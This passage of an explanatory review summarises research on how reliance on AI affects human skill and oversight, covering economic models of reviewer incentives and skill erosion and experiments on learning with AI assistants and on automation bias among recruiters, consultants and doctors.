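When workers can move between firms, the AI's capability also affects engagement. Workers in the model learn by closing the gap between themselves and the AI, so a more capable AI lets the firm offer a more attractive job, and engagement rises. Greater reliability can now raise or lower engagement. Workers learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes leaves them to cope without it, which makes the job attractive. If the system fails too often, though, the firm earns too little from each worker to make competing for them worthwhile. Engagement can therefore peak at intermediate reliability.

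In the numerical example, engagement peaks at an intermediate level of reliability, where the AI fails about half the time. Few firms would leave a task to such a system, and for the more reliable systems they do use, the example implies that people practise less as reliability rises. The peak weakens or disappears if people learn only from working alongside a functioning AI, or only from failures.

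Worker mobility can increase training, but when workers give little attention to the skills a job builds, firms train less than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may benefit from the training. In one example, a firm that trains fully earns 7.465 per worker, while an otherwise identical competitor that trains nobody and later hires from the same pool earns 7.732.

The model assumes that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill however little they practise, which limits what its results can tell us about experts. Bainbridge worried about such people, the experienced operators who had once been better than the controller.

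### Paying people to stay alert

Skilled reviewers are useful only if they have a reason to check the AI's work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human–AI contracting paradox, in which motivating people to oversee AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable.

A more accurate AI can make it more expensive to motivate a reviewer to check its work. Suppose that checking a case takes effort the reviewer values at £2 and has a 50% chance of catching any error. Her employer pays a bonus for every case that turns out right. If the AI errs on one case in ten, checking raises her chance of the bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £40 to make checking worth her while. If the AI errs on one case in a hundred, the bonus must be at least £400, and the employer pays it on nearly every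 case because the AI is nearly always right.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy the employer observes, the cost of sustaining any human effort at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Bastani and Cachon find that a firm may then prefer a less reliable AI.

The result depends heavily on that method of payment. The employer could instead pay the reviewer for each error she catches, rather than for each correct case. Real errors may be too rare to motivate her, but the employer can plant some. With a planted error in one case in ten and £40 for each one caught, the expected payment is £2 a case, which just covers her effort, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the employer has to penalise false alarms, or she will flag everything.

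### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, people's skill is useful only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan consider the more common situation in which a person and an automated checker examine the same work, so skill is useful every day. Improving the checker then reduces the person's everyday value.

These models describe reviewers with two rates. The detection rate is the share of faulty changes that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good changes that she rejects. Both are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but also rejects every good change. The examples here use a false-alarm rate of 5% unless otherwise stated.

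Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into one score. Imagine that every change looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Good changes form one bell curve of suspicion and faulty ones form another, further to the right. The score, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

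d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For a reviewer who catches half the errors, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, so her d′ is 1.645. The square of d′ is convenient because the squares add up when sources of evidence are independent. Her 2.71 consists of 0.25 that an untrained person would have and 2.46 from expertise. A checker worth 6.25 brings the total to 8.96, and the pair catch 91.1% of errors.

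Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each organisation bears the full cost of missed errors and chooses how much practice and training to pay for. The checker works for a long time, then suddenly fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
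| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is the safest on an ordinary day but the weakest when the checker fails, mostly because extra evidence has diminishing returns. Suppose reviewers with as little expertise as the third organisation keeps were trained enough to raise their contribution to the squared score by one. They would catch about ten percentage points more errors alongside the weakest checker, but only about 0.2 points more alongside the strongest, which would hardly justify the cost of training. If the checker failed, the same improvement would catch about 16 points more.

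The organisation is acting sensibly by its own standards. Over a long period that includes checker failures, it misses an average of 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During those failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. This difference matters if errors are more common when the checker is down. The average is therefore the wrong measure if the same software change disables the checker and introduces bugs, or if an attacker waits for an outage.

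An organisation could instead set a minimum, for example that its people must always be able to catch half the errors without the checker. The organisations with the two weaker checkers already meet this minimum, so it costs them nothing extra. For the one with the best checker, it adds about 15% to the combined cost of maintenance and missed errors, but the total is still well below what the others pay. That looks like a small cost for the protection, though the prices are invented. Reviewers can also catch more errors during the outage by accepting more false alarms. If the third organisation's reviewers wrongly reject 20% of good changes instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%.

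The main result can fail when a tool makes an expert more valuable, for example by laying out evidence that only an expert can interpret, because the firm then has more reason to keep its experts. Very strict limits on false alarms can have the same effect if the checker is weak. The human and the checker must also supply independent evidence. If both rely on the same faulty documentation, adding their scores overstates how much they catch.

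### How much skill to hold before training can help

Retraining after a failure doesn't protect the decisions that people make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose the required level of skill is 1, people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. The organisation must rely on its existing skill for the present decision and the next three. If it starts at 1, skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To still have the required skill at the last of these decisions, it needs to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

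The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods to help, the starting level would have to be about 3.2 times the requirement. These levels are in units of squared d′, so for shorter delays the difference in the percentage of errors caught is smaller than the ratio suggests. A team that must never fall below 50% detection during the four-period wait needs to start at about 60%. Trainees who are due to finish during the wait reduce the reserve needed, as does any practice people get from the outage itself, while staff departures increase it.

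Gan and Gan propose that organisations measure these quantities directly. Reviewers would judge fresh cases with known answers, some clean and some with planted errors, once with the checker and once without it. Testing the checker alone shows how much it could contribute. If reviewers gain less than that, they may be deferring to the checker or relying on the same evidence as it does. Repeated tests and records of practice show how fast skill fades and what restores it. A firm could then set a minimum amount of unaided checking, much as regulators do for pilots and reactor operators, but base it on a detection target instead of hours.

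These tests need more cases than a firm might expect. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8. That is small enough to distinguish the intermediate organisation's 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need to catch 90% of errors, but far too large to detect the illustration's skill loss of 0.37 in one period. A firm with twelve reviewers would probably have to pool their results, so it might learn that the team was getting worse but not which reviewers were.

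### When a whole population adopts AI

Two models from late 2026 represent a large population of people who copy whoever seems to be doing well, rather than a single employer. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), each person works either alone or with AI. Working alone builds skill, while using AI erodes it. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use AI, because their output becomes less original. If the erosion of skill outweighs the loss of originality, the population can settle into either of two stable states, low AI use with high skill or high AI use with low skill.

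People switch to AI at a much higher level of benefit than the level at which they switch back. In the simplified example, unaided expert work is worth 1. As the basic benefit of AI slowly rises, most people keep working unaided until the benefit reaches about 0.925, and then adoption jumps. If the benefit later falls, they keep using AI until the benefit is down to about 0.325, because most of them now have so little skill that even poor AI is better than working alone.

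*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) removes the effect of lost originality and finds that skill erosion alone produces a similar gap between the conditions for adopting AI and for abandoning it. Experts adopt AI only if it beats expert work. A population that depends on AI returns to working without it only if a lone person who stops using it can regain enough skill to impress others before giving up. In one example, the value of AI-assisted work must fall to about 0.32 for this to happen, or to about 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. How fast they lost the skill doesn't affect this threshold. A period of low prices could therefore leave people relying on AI after prices have gone back up.

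These results apply better to freelancers or students than to firms. The people in both models copy what works for others without checking whether they still have the skill to do it themselves. A firm can check, and it can pay for retraining through a period of low output that no individual would tolerate. Retraining also requires someone who can still teach, a condition that *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* examines in its model of juniors learning from seniors.

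### The assumptions that matter most

Whether better AI solves the problem depends largely on whether the AI in the model can fail. In Caosun and Aral's worked example, raising α from 1 to above 1.25 turns the long-run loss into a gain. AI is improving fast enough that many firms might pass 1.25 before the seven good years are over. *Managing the Human Fallback* notes that AI generated about three-quarters of Google's new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025. In Gan and Gan's model, however, the same improvement leaves people less able to cope with an outage. Both could be right about the same software team if its output never falls below its old level but its engineers can't review a change when the checker goes down.

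The definition of practice matters almost as much. In Caosun and Aral's equations, AI use always reduces net learning, which rules out AI that teaches. They acknowledge this, and also that a programmer who forgets a language may become better at designing systems. Gan and Gan allow training to replace lost practice, so a firm can maintain skill by paying for training. Yang and colleagues distinguish between kinds of task, and in their example a beginner should do instructive tasks by hand and give repetitive ones to AI. This is sensible advice, but it relies on a reward of 100 when a skilled person handles a novel task and 1 when AI does. Those values already describe mathematics poorly, one of the fields they discuss, because AI now solves mathematical problems that people could not.

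Caosun and Aral's usual value for the speed of skill loss implies a half-life of 2.3 years, while earlier studies cited by Frigerio and colleagues imply weeks to months for cognitive skills. Faster loss does not necessarily make outcomes worse, because the patient employer sees the damage sooner and uses less AI. In the worked example, a half-life of six months reduces this employer's AI use from 0.125 to about 0.03, and long-run output is 0.999. The equations also have skill returning as quickly as it is lost, which may be wrong for a diagnostician who took ten years to train.

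Researchers have estimated very little of this from data. Caosun and Aral used an occupational database to score how much judgement different jobs require, as a rough stand-in for β, but they did not measure α. The scores separated three experiments in which AI helped weaker workers more from two in which it helped stronger workers more. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of job, but it rests on only five experiments and does not test whether skill fades. Gan and Gan's percentages come from simulations, and the rates of learning and loss in the numerical examples of *Managing the Human Fallback* are illustrative.

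Experiments inside firms could provide the missing estimates. Caosun and Aral suggest randomising how intensively workers use AI and testing them without it at the start and every six months. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, testing their unaided detection during the rollout, and separately randomising extra training to see whether it prevents the decline. Such a study would take years to produce a useful estimate of skill loss, and the firm would probably want to replace the tool before the study ended.

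## Experiments on what people learn when AI helps them

In their equations, Caosun and Aral assume that the more a worker uses AI, the less she learns. Randomised experiments mostly support this when the AI will give finished answers, but several trials contradict it when the AI gives hints or explanations instead. Nearly all of these experiments test whether people acquire a new skill, so they are better evidence on never-skilling than on deskilling.

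### Learning a programming library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python package that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. The programmers first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

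The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, Tamkin's employer. The gap in the paper itself is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The averages were 0.74 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

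The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The time limit probably makes the benefit look smaller than it was, because four people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished.

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio but not to programming, which makes the result more relevant to employers, since experienced engineers have to learn new tools throughout their careers.

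Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
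| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no assistant. People chose their own approach, and keener programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, so these scores don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

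### Why finding errors matters most

The gap between the groups was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to identify and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they plausibly suggest that people without the assistant learned more because they had more errors to fix. The typical person without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical person with it. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting a background function without waiting for its result, and fixing one of these taught a concept that the quiz later tested. Bainbridge had similarly argued that operators learn a process by acting on it and seeing what happens.

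Debugging skill matters more for oversight than the ability to write code. An engineer who supervises an AI agent can look up a forgotten command or have the agent write the line. But she still has to notice when code that runs without errors does the wrong thing, and understand why well enough to say what should change. If she asks the agent whether its own work is correct, she is no longer an independent check on it. The lowest quiz scores in the trial came from the four people who relied on the assistant for debugging.

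Answering questions about short pieces of code is much easier than reviewing an agent's changes to a large system. Experiments that plant errors in AI output, or try designs meant to make people check it, test the ability to review more directly.

### When an agent writes the code

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 54 computing students, who each built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know that they would be tested afterwards.

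The agent's users built better websites in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code, with an effect size above 0.8. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Some of the questions only tested whether students knew which functions the code contained, which anyone could find by opening the file. The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their sites with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better because they started with better code, and did worse only after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version. An employer would care about the unadjusted result too, since the better code is part of what the agent provides.

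These students had lost track of what was in their own website more than they had lost skill, and an hour of reading might have fixed that. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, which was still below the average for chatbot users. Those who let edits through automatically scored 62%, but they also knew less about web development to begin with.

Chatbot users who knew more about web development built better websites. Prior knowledge made little difference to the websites agent users built, though it still predicted who understood the code. A manager who looks only at finished work could therefore struggle to tell which members of an agent-assisted team can review that work.

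### An open chatbot and a tutor that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these trials, which took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned each of about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to practise with an open chatbot based on GPT-4, a guided tutor based on the same model, or only their textbooks and notes.

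Each class had four 90-minute sessions. The teacher went over a topic, the students practised with whatever help they had been given, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both practice and exam counted towards their grades. In the table, each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
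|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no detectable difference) |

The guided tutor differed from the open chatbot only in its instructions. These contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of mistakes teachers expected students to make. They also told the tutor to ask for the student's own work first, give hints gradually, and never provide the full solution.

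Because the tutor had both correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, the comparison can't show directly which change protected the students. Bastani and colleagues therefore examined the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong, but there was no clear sign that they did. The students seem to have copied its answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong. Their most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?" Students with the tutor increasingly attempted the problems and asked for help with them.

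A more accurate chatbot would therefore not have solved the problem, and might have made copying more tempting. The tutor prevented the harm and more than doubled students' practice scores, but it did not raise their exam scores. The students who used it believed that it had, and those with the open chatbot did not realise that they had done worse. An employer who asks trainees whether AI is helping them learn may get equally unreliable answers.

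### Taking the help away after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on what happens when people suddenly lose AI help. The experiments involved 1,222 adults recruited online, and each lasted about 15 minutes. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. After five to twelve problems, the sidebar was removed without warning, and they had to do the last three problems alone. Other participants worked without AI throughout.

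| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Effect size for solving | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped, after AI / never had AI | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% | 8% / 1% |
| Effect size for skipping | 0.27 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.42 |

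The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions because it screened everyone with an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

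In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the final problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had used it for hints. The people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the control group. They can't have learned anything from an AI they didn't use, so they must have been more able or more determined to begin with. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so their higher score isn't strong evidence that hints are better.

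Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, but the people with AI had practised less, and Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also made unaided work feel slower and harder. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing the help and stopped trying, since they received the same pay either way. An engineer whose AI goes down during an emergency has far more reason to persist, and AI outages in customer support are a better test of how people cope when their job depends on it.

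In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues. In the middle phase, some people could click to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged, for either a small or a large points penalty. By the final phase, when nobody had help, people who never had access had improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those who faced the large penalty and 1.32 for those who faced the small one.

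This difference is only suggestive because it meets a looser statistical standard than researchers normally use. People who had cheap help were also as accurate in the final phase as those who never had help, but they took about 112 seconds per puzzle rather than 92. Perhaps most usefully, people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. How often they asked made no difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for this. This suggests that people should try first and ask later, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to do so.

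People may not follow that advice if left to themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported three studies with 2,691 participants, who expected AI to save them 56 seconds on simple tasks when it saved about 8. In one of the studies, participants who had been required to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by working alone.

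### Trials in which AI help did no harm

Some trials found clear benefits. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 participants, mathematics scores rose by 17% among people who had help written by ChatGPT and by under 2% among those who had no help. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial in which undergraduate physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, where they work on problems instead of only listening.

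Other trials found little effect on learning either way. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Karny and colleagues found AI helped people while they had it, with no later loss or gain in skill. Wiles and colleagues got a similar result with consultants who had no technical background. According to Shen and Tamkin, AI let these consultants do data-science tasks, but they lost the ability when the AI was removed, an effect Wiles and colleagues compared to an "exoskeleton". A firm that assumed its consultants had learned to do these tasks would be in trouble during an AI outage, even though the consultants had lost none of their earlier skills.

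The design of the help explains part of the difference between these trials and the harmful ones. The physics tutor and the guided tutor in Turkey both left students to do much of the thinking, while the open chatbot and Liu and colleagues' assistant would do it for them. Wu and colleagues cite chess research by Poulidis and colleagues, which found that the effect of AI help depended on whether it told players which move to make or only directed their attention. But design can't explain all of the difference, because the guided tutor prevented harm but produced no gain.

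The help available to the comparison group also matters. The people without ChatGPT in the mathematics trial had no help, and someone who is stuck alone may learn very little. Shen and Tamkin's comparison group had web search, and the Turkish students had just had a lesson on the topic. For an employer, the relevant comparison is therefore with the help a junior would have without the AI. The AI may be a poor replacement for a senior colleague who would have explained the problem, but it may well be an improvement if the junior would otherwise have stayed stuck. Shen and Tamkin's trial can't settle this because it did not compare AI with human help.

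People also learn less when they are trying to finish a task. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could, whereas the physics students were there to learn. Most workplaces are more like the programming trial in this respect, so a company that wants the benefits of a tutor probably has to set aside time for learning as well as choose the right tool. These explanations come from comparing trials that differ in many ways, and a trial that varied the tool and the time pressure separately would test them better.

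*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) adds some support for the importance of thinking. People performed better while they had AI but had no reliable advantage afterwards. Only the group that most often reasoned aloud in its conversations with the AI clearly outperformed people who had never had it. Those who did best with the AI also tended to do worse without it, so good AI-assisted work may be a misleading guide to who could take over if the AI failed.

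### Whether the effects last

Most of these researchers tested people within minutes of the AI-assisted work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* is right that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. A gap of six percentage points might disappear by the next day, or it might grow if people rely on AI every day for a year.

Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting disadvantage.

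Observational studies cover longer periods than experiments but are weaker evidence of cause. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students did better on mathematical word problems when unsupervised and worse on supervised tests. AI use is a likely explanation, since AI could easily solve such problems for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. These contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively, or very able people may learn well however they practise.

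The trials are weakest on deskilling because nobody in them started with an expert skill and then let AI do the work for months. The long workplace experiment that Caosun and Aral propose would test this, but it would be hard to keep the groups separate for that long. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording everyone's screen, which is practical for an hour but not for a year. If many people in the comparison group secretly use AI, a long trial will underestimate AI's effect on skill.

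## Experiments on whether people catch AI mistakes and on designs that help

A programmer who can find a bug unaided may miss it once an AI reviewer has approved the code. Experiments on this problem compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. People are usually more accurate with AI than without it, but the pair tends to do worse than the better of the two alone, partly because people accept some of the AI's mistakes and reject some of its correct answers.

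### People, AI and the pair

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23. The second comparison is stricter, and it matters more to an employer who could use the AI without a person.

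The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who tested the same interface on different tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

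Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If they are right, a radiologist who loses skill, for example, would make more mistakes of her own and become worse at noticing the AI's.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair fell short of the better partner by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair beat the better partner by 0.19, although that gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision and the person had the final say. Someone making a picture with AI can instead supply the idea and leave the routine detail to the machine. The gain may therefore come from dividing the work rather than from anything special about creative tasks.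 Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to tell whether dividing the work helps.

Most of these systems were much simpler than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The second comparison comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

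In the newer experiments, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways. Dividing the work also raises a concern about skill, because people stop practising the part the AI takes over.

### Whether the experiments are too pessimistic

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

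In experiments where the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by about 0.3, though the plausible range includes zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies might explain this result. Feedback could plausibly help, because explanations are hard to judge for people who never learn which ones led to wrong answers.

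However, many workplaces resemble the experiments in which participants received no feedback. An engineer who approves a security hole may not find out for a year, and a recruiter never learns how the people she rejected would have performed.

People may also do better if they can question the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right. Talking with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and talking with a much weaker model, which scored only 39% alone, raised it by 16. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

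Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received the AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different kinds of question and different AI systems, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that conversation made the difference. GPT-4o also scored only 71% alone, so people had more room to contribute than they would with a current model.

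The people who did best alone often, but not always, did best with AI. In the older experiment, people varied almost as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgement was. A company that appoints its best programmer to review AI code may therefore not be choosing its best reviewer.

### Trying less when the AI is better

People may check less because checking seems less worthwhile. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants for a software job were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the correct decision for each one. Each recruiter judged 44 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

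Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. Recruiters with the 85% AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% AI, spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice.

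This result came mainly from experienced recruiters. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but they were wrong every time they overruled the perfect AI. Experience helps people check an AI's advice only when the AI makes mistakes they can recognise.

In Dell'Acqua's accompanying model, AI can do harm when it is good enough for people to relax but still makes mistakes that matter. A useless AI does no harm, because a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer. A perfect AI does no harm either, even if nobody checks it, so it doesn't follow that companies should buy worse AI. An AI that is wrong on 15% of applications is well inside the harmful range, but one that is wrong on one in 10,000 might not be. Paying people to stay alert can help, though the cost may rise as the AI improves.

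In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group on tasks that AI could do well and on one that it could not. Margondai and colleagues report that, on the tasks AI could do well, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The other task combined a tricky statistical problem with misleading data. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports in an extract published by Big Think that 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used AI.

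Boston Consulting Group had chosen that task because the AI would get it wrong. The result shows what can happen when consultants use AI for a task it can't do, but not how often they meet such tasks. The experiment first circulated in 2023, and current models can do many things that earlier ones could not. Even with better models, though, a consultant starting a task often doesn't know whether the AI can do it. She may find it harder to tell as failures become rarer and more subtle.

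### Doctors who follow wrong advice and ignore right advice

Doctors make both kinds of mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
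|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps in the table overstate the harm because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping radiologists. The share of wrong suggestions was also far higher than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. Still, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 breast-imaging residents, more advanced trainees had less than a tenth the odds of showing automation bias than less advanced ones had, though an estimate from so few people is very uncertain.

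An AI can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the table because it includes unaided readings, but the study is very small. The result suggests that readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was clear.

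Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, those given advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. Because every doctor was trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the weakness isn't specific to AI advice.

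The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases, with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

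The researchers suggested that doctors had asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial did find a modest improvement from GPT-4. Margondai and colleagues cite a similar problem in radiology, where AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight.

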